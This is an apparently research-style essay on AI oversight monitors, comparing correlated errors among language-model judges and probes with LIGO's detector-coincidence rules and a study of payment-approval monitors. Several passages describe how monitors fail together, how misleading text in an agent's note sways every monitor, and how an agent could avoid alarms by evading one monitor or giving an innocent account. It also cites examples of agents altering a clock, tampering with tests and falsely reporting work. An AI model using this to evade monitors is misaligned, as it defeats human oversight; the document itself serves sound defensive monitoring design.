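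Language models may also share training data and methods, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

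Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. One pair with no publicly stated connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. If monitors can only flag a transcript or pass it, two wrong verdicts on the same transcript always match, so what matters is how often both monitors are wrong.

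### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Many AI developers use panels of judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' answers. Researchers often summarise the judges' shared errors as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. The formula comes from the variance of the judges' average error. With n independent judges, that variance is 1/n times the variance of one judge's error. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as reducing the number of judges. However large the panel, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ.

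Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges from the same population could not raise this above about 2.6.

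All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

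Some of these shared errors may come from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where the majority label may be only the most popular of several reasonable answers. If nine models share a reasonable minority view, they all count as wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, so having monitors explain themselves may not make them more independent.

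Agreement can be reliable even when the effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product listings, for example whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. An expert checked 100 of their unanimous verdicts and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the expert checked only verdicts that also matched the label the listing was built to have. Kohli's panel had a similar correlation but a much worse record, probably partly because its task was harder.

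Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that the effective number describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority will be. It is even less useful for predicting joint false alarms when flags are rare. At ρ = 0.3, two monitors with a 1% false alarm rate would produce 3,070 joint false alarms in the million transcripts. They count as about 1.54 independent votes, but raising 1% to the power of 1.54 would predict only about 840.

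An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. In one panel of ten judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, the majority was wrong on 319 pairs of answers. Removing one group of judges with correlated errors made the majority right on 104 of those pairs.

An average correlation can hide a pair of monitors that make the same mistakes, which is a particular danger for a two-of-three rule. Suppose two of the three monitors are effectively copies of each other and the third is independent. The average correlation is only 0.33, but the copies always form a majority, so the third monitor never affects the result. In the million transcripts, the rule would raise 9,999 false alarms, compared with 300 from three independent monitors. A company should therefore check the correlation of each pair as well as the average.

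### Models from different companies and families

Models from different companies can still make many of the same mistakes, although mixing companies or model families is the obvious remedy. Hossain and colleagues tested three of the stronger models of 2026 as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the three chose the better answer 91–93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, higher than in Kohli's panel, and when one judge was wrong another was wrong 64% of the time. On 300 pairs that test judgments of safety, the correlation was 0.60.

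The first of these estimates is based on few mistakes, since a judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about 32 errors in 400 tries. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68, and even the low end is far from independence. Pairs of frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another.

Kohli also found little benefit from mixing families. The average correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

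Gorbett and colleagues found a clearer difference in correlation, but little difference in how often models made the same errors. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, using probes that read the models' activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With a second type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly lower within families, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%.

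A lower correlation made so little difference partly because the probes made many mistakes. With individual error rates of around 20%, two probes often err together by chance, and correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. When monitors rarely raise false alarms, correlation accounts for nearly all of the overlap. If two monitors each flag 1% of benign transcripts, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint false alarms in the million transcripts from about 3,660 to 2,670. That reduction would be well worthwhile, but it depends on the correlations being the same for rare false flags as for common mistakes about true and false claims. The difference between families also became too small to distinguish from chance when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

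### Pairing a strong monitor with a weak one

Mixing strong and weak models reduces correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones on RewardBench. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8.

But small judges also make many more mistakes of their own. The frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average, and the small ones 66%. Putting these averages into the joint-error formula gives a rough idea of what happens when a second judge checks a frontier judge's verdict:

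| Second judge | Share of the first judge's mistakes it repeats | Share of the first judge's correct verdicts it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge | 50% | 94% |
| A small open-weight judge | 43% | 67% |

The small judge's errors are nearly independent, but it is wrong so often that it still repeats 43% of the frontier judge's mistakes. It also rejects a third of the correct verdicts, which another frontier judge would nearly always confirm. More independent votes did not improve decisions either. The mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

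A weak monitor could still work well alongside a strong one if the company set the weak monitor's threshold low. Suppose the strong monitor flags 1% of benign transcripts and 80% of harmful ones, while the weak one flags 30% of benign transcripts and 95% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the false alarms in the million transcripts to about 3,000 and still catches 76 of the 100 harmful ones. That is better than using two strong monitors with a correlation of 0.3. But if the weak monitor had a correlation of 0.07 with the strong one on benign transcripts, the false alarms would rise to about 6,200.

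*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) provides the closest evidence on monitors themselves. Jha had 24 open-weight models look for deliberate backdoors in Python programs, of which 172 contained one and 1,203 did not. The models came from nine lineages, groups that share the same original training. Jha scored how well each model found backdoors at false alarm rates of up to 10%. Random guessing would score 0.05, and the models scored between 0.03 and 0.80.

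The better monitors agreed with each other more on the programs with backdoors. Jha attributes this to good monitors finding the same backdoors, while weak ones disagree because each makes different mistakes. A company that chose monitors because they disagreed would therefore tend to pick bad ones. Replacing a monitor's partner with an equally skilled one from another lineage changed the pair's score by less than 0.01, which could be chance. No method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its monitors beat the best single monitor on new data.

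Other evidence favours panels. As Jha recounts, Koran and colleagues built 12 monitors from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompts and training. Nearly 95% of the diverse five-monitor panels did better than a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. This is fairly consistent with Jha's own finding that panels helped most when their members were weak.

Jha's panels, however, averaged their members' scores instead of requiring each monitor to raise a flag. Jha also measured agreement on programs with backdoors, where it is useful under a coincidence rule because both monitors catch the same attacks. The rule's false alarm rate depends on whether strong monitors also agree on harmless programs that look suspicious.

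Jha found that among 22 monitors, pairs from the same lineage agreed significantly more than pairs from different lineages, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two more monitors. A company should measure how often the monitors it plans to use agree, because a result from another group of models may not apply to them.

### Reading activations instead of text

Two monitors could also use different methods, with one reading a model's text output and the other using a probe on its activations. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of text readers with pairs of probes on the same true-or-false claims, but they did not test mixed pairs. The text readers gave a probability that each claim was true. To make the comparison fair, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that text readers and probes accepted the same share of claims.

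Two text readers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and two probes 9.1%. The joint-error formula shows where the improvement came from:

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap predicted by independence, p₁p₂ | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were slightly more correlated than those of the text monitors (0.28 versus 0.25), which suggests that replacing two text monitors with two probes would not by itself make the errors more independent. The comparison also does not show that activations are inherently a better source, because Gorbett and colleagues had trained the probes on labelled examples but not the text monitors.

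### A lower bound that needs no labels

The joint-error formula needs p₁, p₂ and ρ, and a company can calculate those only if it knows which transcripts are benign. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. It works like this:

1. Write two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72.
2. Show each claim separately to two models and ask whether it is true.
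3. Count the pairs of claims for which both models accept both claims.

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must have made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is true. If two models both accept the pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the models' shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues call this bound the consistency floor.

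Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, a shared error rate of 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. When both reject it, their answers are consistent but wrong, and nobody can distinguish them from correct answers without labels.

For text outputs with the adjusted thresholds, the floor included between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes, it included between 5% and 77%. A low floor is therefore no evidence that two models rarely make the same mistake.

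A company could use this method on AI monitors by asking each one, in separate runs, whether it is true that an agent had permission to delete some files and whether it is true that the agent did not. Monitors that say yes to both are probably responding to the wording of the question. The method would miss the more worrying case in which a harmless but odd deletion wrongly convinces both monitors that the agent had no permission, because their answers would be consistent. The two statements must also be exact opposites, which is harder to ensure with permissions than with numbers. If a user approved the deletion of some files but not others, it may be unclear which statement is true.

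### From test questions to agent transcripts

Most of these studies measured errors that are far more common than false flags should be. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the main test, and the probes that Gorbett and colleagues studied were wrong on about a fifth of false claims. Monitors in everyday use might each wrongly flag 1% of benign transcripts or fewer, and their errors could be more or less correlated than those in the studies.

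The earlier example of odd transcripts shows how the correlation could be higher. Each monitor flagged half of the odd transcripts and 0.5% of the rest, and the correlation was about 0.25. Suppose the company raises both thresholds so that each monitor flags only 0.1% of ordinary transcripts but still flags half of the odd ones. Each monitor then raises fewer false alarms, but the correlation rises to about 0.41 because most of the remaining false alarms are on odd transcripts, which both monitors are prone to flag. If most false alarms instead come from transcripts that barely cross the threshold, raising it could reduce the correlation.

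Evidence from AI agents also points to substantial overlap in errors. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two AI agents that triaged 82,332 cases. One was wrong on 19.3% of them and the other on 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases. Both were in fact wrong on 13.4%, and the correlation between their errors was 0.61. Of the errors that dangerously underrated a case, 90.6% occurred when the two agents agreed. However, these agents were sorting cases, not looking for misbehaviour by another AI.

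In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that read the records of agents using tools. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39% to 58% of alarms were false. The monitors often gave false and real alarms similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them. The similar scores make adding a second monitor attractive, but they may also mean that the benign cases look enough like misbehaviour to mislead it too.

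*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors based on language models, suggests one way monitors could make the same mistake. For one class of misbehaviour, false alarms rose sharply when monitors had to provide evidence for their verdicts, apparently because they overinterpreted suspicious text that was easy to quote. Two monitors given that instruction could easily flag the same harmless passage. This is a drawback of the stricter coincidence rule, which requires monitors to identify the action they flag.

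Nobody seems to have published a count of how often two monitors wrongly flag the same benign agent transcripts. Making one should be fairly easy, since Hall and Thompson, for example, already have the verdicts of five AI auditors on MALT. If each auditor had a 5% false alarm rate and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, two auditors would both flag about 17 of MALT's hand-reviewed benign transcripts, compared with two or three if their errors were independent. That difference is large enough to detect. The five auditors make ten pairs, so the same verdicts would also show whether auditors from different companies share fewer false alarms.

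## Separate evidence or separate analysts

When two models judge the same material, they often make the same mistakes, even if different companies built them. LIGO also runs several search programs on the same detector data, but it looks for agreement between the detectors and does not require the programs to agree. This suggests that AI monitors should perhaps count as separate only if they read separate evidence.

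### Several programs, one set of data

PyCBC and GstLAL, the programs that searched for GW150914, are now part of a larger group. LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA send alerts to astronomers, and *Online Pipelines*, part of their public guide to these alerts, gives two reasons for running several programs. If one fails, the others keep working, and tests with simulated signals suggest that two or more programs find more signals than any one alone.

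Each program has its own method of ranking candidates and estimating how often noise would produce them. An automatic alert goes out if any one program gives a candidate a low enough false alarm rate. Every extra program is another chance for a false alarm, so LIGO makes the threshold stricter as it adds programs. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis* describes the correction for significant merger alerts, which counts five merger searches and one program that matches gravitational-wave candidates with events such as gamma-ray bursts. The threshold allows each program one false alarm every six months, so the six should raise about one a month in total. When there was one fewer search, the threshold was one every five months.

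A candidate also needs support from only one program to enter LIGO's catalogue. According to *GWTC-5.0*, GstLAL estimated that noise would produce an event like GW240716_034900 less than once in 100,000 years, while PyCBC estimated 3.5 times a year. The event is in the catalogue's more reliable group, which requires an estimate below one a year from at least one program. Requiring both estimates to fall below that limit would have excluded it.

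Corroboration comes from the detectors instead. Every program tries to pair triggers from different detectors, though some also accept a trigger from only one. When several programs report the same merger, LIGO chooses one report to represent it. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Change Log* records a 2019 rule giving preference to reports based on more detectors.

Agreement between programs is still some evidence that an alert is real. LIGO later retracted nine of the 114 significant alerts in the latest part of the catalogue. Three were early warnings that the full searches did not confirm, and the other six were each significant in only one program. A second program can catch a weakness in the first one's method, but it cannot remove a glitch from the data they both use.

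Shared mistakes are much less of a problem when one program is enough to raise an alarm. If two programs raise the same false alarm, the total number of false alarms is lower than the correction allows for. *A Unified p_astro for Gravitational Waves* (2023) makes a similar point about the catalogues, where ignoring the correlation between programs is conservative. When programs must agree, shared mistakes add false alarms instead.

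Several models that read one transcript are like LIGO's programs, which all analyse the same data. So a company with three such models could raise an alarm when any of them flags a transcript, and set each model's threshold so that it flags a third of a percent of benign transcripts. The total false alarm rate would be at most 1%, no matter how much the models' mistakes overlap. Whether this catches more misbehaviour than one model with a 1% false alarm rate depends on how many detections each model loses at the stricter threshold.

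### Twelve monitors and three records

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested what happens when monitors read different evidence. An AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors decide whether the payment should go ahead. Three records show the correct payment: the supplier's invoice, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal.

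Zanolini used four small open-weight models, one each from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model read each of the three records separately, which made twelve monitors. Every monitor also saw the user's request, the proposed payment and a note in which the agent justified it. The payments were fictional, so Zanolini knew which were correct. In most cases, one of the records was false or some of the text was meant to mislead the monitors.

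A monitor could make two kinds of mistake, approving a fraud or blocking a correct payment. Monitors that wrongly approved the same fraud had all read the same record, while monitors that wrongly blocked payments were spread across all three records. Despite this difference, a pilot study treated the two kinds of mistake as one problem and concluded that no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could avoid both.

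Zanolini then ran a second study with 6,560 new cases, fixing the predictions and the criteria for success before querying any model. The four main predictions had these results:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitors that wrongly approve the same fraud all read the same record | Held in 99.9% of 3,120 fraud cases |
| Some rule could withstand every tested attack, in both directions | Failed |
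| Counting records blocks fewer correct payments than counting votes, at equal safety | Held, 0.9% against 7.4% |
| Knowing which monitors share a record or a model family predicts joint mistakes better than knowing the family alone | Held, with a rank correlation of 0.63 against 0.01 |

The rule that counts records approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule, which gives more weight to more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. Both let through 0.1% of frauds. These are error rates under attack, and they would presumably be lower for ordinary payments.

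Simple vote counts did much worse. One false record can mislead all four of its readers, so a safe threshold is at least five approvals. A threshold of five blocked 33% of correct payments, because misleading text often left fewer than five monitors approving. A majority vote blocked 57%, and requiring all twelve to approve blocked 99%. The rule that counts records can approve a payment with two votes if they come from readers of different records.

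### The test that failed

The failed prediction was about the worst case, in which one attack causes some monitors to approve a fraud and another causes some to block a correct payment. If every monitor errs under at least one of these attacks, no rule can handle both.

In one case, misleading text caused ten of the twelve monitors to reject correct payments. The two monitors that still approved them had both read the invoice. A false invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud while the other ten rejected it. The verdicts would be identical in both cases, so any rule for combining them would either block the correct payments or allow the fraud. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting such an outcome as a negative result, and did so.

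Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, solved the problem for the attacks in the study. The engine is an ordinary program that compares the payment with the vendor record, and text cannot manipulate it. In the difficult case, it approved the payment along with the two invoice readers, so the approvals came from two records. With the engine included, counting records blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

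The engine can still be wrong if the vendor record is false. A company would need 2b + 1 monitors that text cannot influence, each with its own record, to let correct payments through when b records are false and every language model has been misled. For one false record, that means three rule engines. Zanolini concedes that three engines with three structured records could handle this payment task without any AI. Language models are more useful when a record is an email or a web page, or when the action, such as a contract clause, has no fields to compare.

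The study covers one artificial task, and its records were independent by design. Two company databases that copy their entries from the same source would count as one record. Even with independent records, the rule has a small weakness, because a single mistake by a reader of a second record can let a fraud through. A stricter version that prevented this blocked 13.2% of correct payments, far more than Zanolini had predicted.

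### One model with two records

Two copies of one model that read different records resemble LIGO's two sites, which have matching equipment but record data separately. Two different models that read the same transcript are more like two search programs analyzing the same data, even though using different models may seem more independent than using one model twice.

Zanolini tried this with several larger models, each reading the three records separately, though these tests were not pre-registered. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made mistakes only when the record they read was false. Requiring approvals based on two records produced no errors on the held-out data, while requiring all three blocked 31% of correct payments.

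The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse. All three copies read the agent's note, and misleading text in it often affected all of them. Even the best of the rules that stopped every fraud blocked about 35% of correct payments. Separate records therefore help with mistakes that come from a record, but they cannot correct a weakness in the model when every copy receives the same misleading input.

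A model's tendencies can matter too. In a further test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice email contained a line that looked like a sign of tampering, although the payment details matched. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. If only one record looks suspicious, readers of the other two can still approve the payment, but if all three do and Opus reads them all, its tendency to reject could affect every verdict.

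### A probe and a transcript reader

A probe reads the agent's activations, so it has information that a transcript reader lacks. But the activations and the transcript come from the same session, so the two monitors resemble H1 and H2, the two detectors that shared the Hanford site. For example, a harmless story about a plotting robot appears in the transcript and also affects the activations, so both monitors may flag it.

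The probe is more independent when the error is in how the company prepared the transcript, such as when software drops the message in which a user gave permission. The agent received that message, so its activations may differ from those of an agent that knowingly breaks a rule. The company would have to test whether a probe can detect that difference.

A probe and a transcript reader should therefore be treated as partly separate at most. Counting the benign sessions that both flag would show how separate they are.

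### The agent's own account

An agent can write anything in an explanation of its work, though the explanation may look like a second record alongside a system log. If an alarm requires both the explanation and the log to look suspicious, the agent can prevent every alarm by giving an innocent account. The log is much better evidence if the agent cannot alter it.

In Zanolini's study, the agent's note also linked monitors that otherwise read different records. When Zanolini hid the note and its misleading text from the twelve small monitors, they wrongly blocked correct payments only slightly more often than when there was no attack.

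The agent's account is still useful as a claim to check. In the earlier case, the agent claimed to have converted a test it had deleted, and comparing its report with the files would have exposed the false claim. The disagreement between the two records is the evidence of misbehaviour, so a rule that looks only for agreement would miss it.

### From approvals to flags

Zanolini's rule governs whether an action may go ahead, while LIGO's coincidence rule governs whether to raise an alarm, so requiring two approvals is different from requiring two flags. The table assumes that each record has one monitor, and that one record is false and misleads the monitor that reads it.

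| Records | Payment | Verdicts | Two approvals required to pay | Two flags required for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Fraud | 1 approval, 2 flags | Blocked | Alarm |
| Three | Correct | 2 approvals, 1 flag | Paid | No alarm |
| Two | Fraud | 1 approval, 1 flag | Blocked | No alarm |
| Two | Correct | 1 approval, 1 flag | Blocked | No alarm |

With three records, the two rules always give the same result. With only two records, the approval rule blocks both the legitimate payment and the fraudulent one, while the alarm rule allows both. Neither rule distinguishes the two payments, so the choice of rule depends on whether it is worse to block a legitimate payment or miss a fraud.

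When several monitors read each record, the natural way to apply LIGO's test is to raise an alarm if the flags come from readers of at least two records. In Zanolini's second study, the five broadest groups of monitors that wrongly rejected correct payments each included readers of all three records, so this rule would have raised a false alarm in all five cases. The approval rule would have handled four of the five correctly, because the remaining approvals also came from readers of two records.

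The false flags spread so widely because every monitor read the agent's note. For flags, then, each monitor needs its own record, and the monitors must share no input that could make them all flag something harmless. A company could give each monitor only its own record and the bare facts of the action, and leave the agent's explanation to a separate check.

### Training detectors to agree

Coincident anomaly detection, or CoAD, uses agreement to train neural networks. *Template-free search for gravitational wave events using coincident anomaly detection* (Ratner, 2026) applied it to LIGO data to look for signals whose shape nobody can predict. One network analyzes Hanford's data and another analyzes Livingston's, without labels showing which stretches contain signals. Training rewards the networks for agreeing more often than they would by chance.

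In simplified form, the reward is:

reward = (1 + β²) × Corr × Cov / (β² × Corr + Cov)

Corr is the correlation between the two networks' outputs. Cov is their covariance, which for yes-or-no flags is the share of cases that both networks flag minus the share expected by chance. Correlation and covariance are both zero when the networks agree only by chance. The reward depends mostly on correlation when β is small and mostly on covariance when β is large, which favours finding as many shared events as possible.

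Ratner trained the networks on 50-millisecond windows of real LIGO noise, adding 100 simulated signals to about 50,000 windows. At a false alarm rate of one a year, CoAD found 86% of simulated bursts in new data, compared with 83% for a network trained with labels. When trained with only 50 signals, CoAD found 53%. Ratner had too little noise data to measure such a low false alarm rate directly, so the estimate multiplies the rates at the two sites, which assumes that their noise is independent.

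The training method relies on the same assumption. CoAD needs two data streams that are unrelated under normal conditions but both respond to the events of interest. If a harmless common cause affects both streams, training rewards the networks for detecting it.

For an AI company, the two streams might be an agent's transcript and a network log. Suppose 1% of sessions are authorised security tests, 0.01% involve real misbehaviour, and both kinds are visible in both streams. Two networks have a correlation of 1 whether they both flag exactly the security tests or both flag exactly the misbehaviour, but their covariance is 0.0099 in the first case and only 0.0001 in the second. With β = 1, the reward is about 0.02 for finding the security tests and 0.0002 for finding the misbehaviour, so training would strongly favour networks that flag the security tests instead of the misbehaviour.

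This is a serious problem for AI monitoring because the transcript and the log describe the same work. A large download appears in both whether or not the agent had permission. CoAD could still help a company find unusual sessions for people to read, but agreement between the networks would not show that a session was harmful.

### Which misbehaviour leaves several records

Much misbehaviour leaves only one record, so monitors can't always rely on separate evidence. Payments are a favourable case because companies already check them against purchase orders, delivery receipts and invoices, partly so that no single person can authorise a fraud. Zanolini expects the results to carry over to similar actions, such as refunds and grants of access, but is less sure about judgement calls or actions with only one reliable record.

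Records also differ in whether they show what an agent did, as a transcript or system log does, or what it was allowed to do, as a list of permissions does. If an agent deletes a database with permission, two activity logs will both show the deletion, and the monitors reading them may raise a false alarm. A permission record could prevent this. A second activity log is more useful when the agent may have left something out of the first or falsified it.

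The possibilities vary widely between kinds of misbehaviour:

| Misbehaviour | Possible evidence besides the transcript |
|---|---|
| Paying the wrong account or granting improper access | Purchase orders, vendor records, permission lists |
| Sending private data outside the company | Network logs, records of who may receive the data |
| Tampering with a test | File history, a fresh run of the original test |
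| Falsely reporting that work is finished | The files the agent produced |
| Deliberately doing poor work | Often only the agent's reasoning or activations |
| Giving a user manipulative advice | Often nothing |

A company that plans ahead can often create a second record for the first four. In METR's example of an agent that altered the clock to make its program look faster, a timer on another machine would have shown the real running time. The agent must not be able to change that timer, and the monitor that reads it should not rely on the agent's explanation of the result.

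Deliberately poor work is harder to confirm. The company could run the task again or give it to another model, but a better result would show only that the task was possible, since the first agent might have made an honest mistake. The agent's reasoning could reveal whether the poor work was deliberate, if it wrote its intention down.

Manipulative advice may leave no evidence outside the conversation. The company could ask five models to read the conversation, but they would all be judging the same words. If an alarm required flags in two separate records, this kind of misbehaviour would never trigger it.

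## Missed signals and flags from a single monitor

LIGO has the same problem with signals that only one site detects, and its analysts have relaxed the coincidence rule to recover them. Their experience is relevant to the last two premises of the argument, that every monitor detects real misbehaviour and that the extra misses do less harm than the avoided false alarms would have.

### How a real signal can register at only one site

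Often the other detector is off. *Observing Gravitational Waves with a Single Detector* (2017) notes that the LIGO detectors rarely run more than 70% of the time. If two detectors each run 70% of the time, independently, both are on 49% of the time and exactly one is on 42% of the time. A strict coincidence rule discards the data from that 42%. Requiring three detectors would discard even more. According to *GWTC-5.0*, the two LIGO sites and Virgo took good data together only about 30% of the time between April 2024 and January 2025.

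A detector can also miss a wave while it is running. An L-shaped detector responds more strongly to waves from some directions than from others, and it registers almost nothing from a few directions. Finally, a glitch can spoil the data at one site just as a wave arrives.

*Establishing significance of gravitational-wave signals from a single observatory* (Cabourn Davies and Harry, 2022) measured the loss from requiring two detectors to agree by adding simulated signals to LIGO's data. Accepting events from a single detector increased the volume of space and time that the search covered by up to 20%, at a false alarm rate of one every two years. In real data from LIGO's third observing run, the method recovered seven such events.

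AI monitors are sometimes unavailable too, and a company should record these cases as "no verdict". If it records them as "benign", a monitor that never read the transcript can block an alarm.

### GW170817 and the Livingston glitch

On 17 August 2017, LIGO recorded gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, an event now called GW170817. A strict coincidence rule would have missed it at first, even though it was the strongest signal LIGO had received until then, with a combined SNR of 32.4.

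The signal from GW170817 stayed in the detectors' frequency range for about 100 seconds. *GW170817* (Abbott, 2017) reports that a glitch occurred at Livingston 1.1 seconds before the stars merged. For less than 5 milliseconds, it overloaded the electronics that control the mirrors' positions. Glitches like this happen every few hours at each LIGO site, at unrelated times, and nobody knows their cause. This one prevented the automatic search from registering the event at Livingston, and Virgo's data arrived late, so the search found the signal only at Hanford. The signal was stronger at Livingston, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 compared with 18.8 at Hanford.

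LIGO recognised it with help from a satellite, which had recorded a gamma-ray burst 1.7 seconds after the merger, and from people who looked at the data. *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817* (2018) describes how manual checks, along with automated monitors, revealed both the glitch and the signal at Livingston. Analysts then blanked out the data around the glitch and reran the search, which this time found the event at both sites. The first sky map made from the cleaned data came out about 4.5 hours after the initial alert, according to *Glitch subtraction from gravitational wave data using adaptive spline fitting* (2023).

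Virgo's SNR was only 2.0, too low for a trigger. Because Virgo was working, the weak signal meant that the source was probably in a part of the sky where Virgo is insensitive. Virgo's data narrowed the search area from 190 square degrees to 31, and telescopes found the source in a nearby galaxy. Livingston's missing trigger was not evidence against a signal, because the glitch had caused it.

Software still has trouble with signals that overlap glitches. *GW-YOLO*, by Soni, Mukund and Katsavounidis, describes a neural network trained to find both in pictures of LIGO's data. When a glitch overlapped the signal, the network found half of the black-hole mergers at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 15, but it found half of the neutron-star mergers only at an SNR of 30.

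### How LIGO assesses one-detector events

LIGO cannot use time slides on a single detector, because there is no second set of triggers to shift. For GW190425, another probable merger of two neutron stars, only Livingston registered a strong signal. Hanford was offline for about two hours, and Virgo's SNR of 2.5 was below the search threshold of 4. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *GW190425*, describe how GstLAL assessed it:

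1. The program gave the event a score, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable such a trigger would be if it came from a real signal with how probable it would be if it came from noise. It takes into account the SNR and how well the trigger's shape fits the template.
2. It estimated the noise from triggers that had no partner at times when more than one detector was running. These are nearly all glitches.
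3. It subtracted a penalty of 14 from the score because the event had only one detector behind it. The analysts had chosen this number by testing the search on simulated signals.
4. It calculated how often noise would produce a score at least as high as the one that remained.

The estimated false-alarm rate was once in 69,000 years. With natural logarithms, a penalty of 14 divides the likelihood ratio by about 1.2 million, so only an event far outside the usual noise can remain significant.

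GstLAL based this estimate on 23.5 days of data, so it had to extrapolate by a factor of about a million. Such figures depend heavily on the method. In a test described in *Realtime search for compact binary mergers* (2020), a fast version of PyCBC gave GW170817 a false alarm rate of one in about a billion years from Hanford alone. Using both LIGO sites, it could only put the rate below one in 17 years. The figures differ because the first was extrapolated from months of data and the second was an upper limit from five hours of data, not because the second detector weakened the evidence.

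Later events show how far programs can disagree:

| Event | Site | SNR | How often noise would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW190425 | Livingston | 12.9 | Once in 69,000 years (GstLAL) |
| GW230529 | Livingston | 11.3–11.6 | Once in 60 years (GstLAL); less than once in 1,000 years (PyCBC and MBTA) |
| GW240420_175625 | Hanford | 9.9–10.0 | Once in 13 years (PyCBC); 350 times a year (GstLAL) |

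GW230529 probably came from a neutron star merging with an unusually light black hole. Abac, Abbott and colleagues (2024) explain in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from the Coalescence* that the three programs extrapolate differently. One of them, MBTA, accepts one-detector events only from lighter pairs, such as those containing a neutron star, partly because their long signals are easier to tell from glitches. GW230529 was significant in all three programs. The weaker GW240420_175625 looks like a discovery or like everyday noise, depending on the program.

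When other detectors are running, their data can also count for or against the event. *A Search for Gravitational Waves from Binary Mergers with a Single Observatory* (2020) combines the odds from the detector that triggered with any support from the others. The same approach would suit AI monitors. A single flag could raise an alarm if it were much stronger than anything the monitor produces on benign transcripts and there were a good explanation for why the other monitors didn't flag the case.

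### A model can hide from one monitor

If both monitors must agree before an alarm is raised, an AI agent can prevent the alarm by evading just one of them. It might do this intentionally or because training has rewarded behaviour that escapes notice. LIGO does not have this problem, because a gravitational wave cannot adapt to avoid the Hanford detector.

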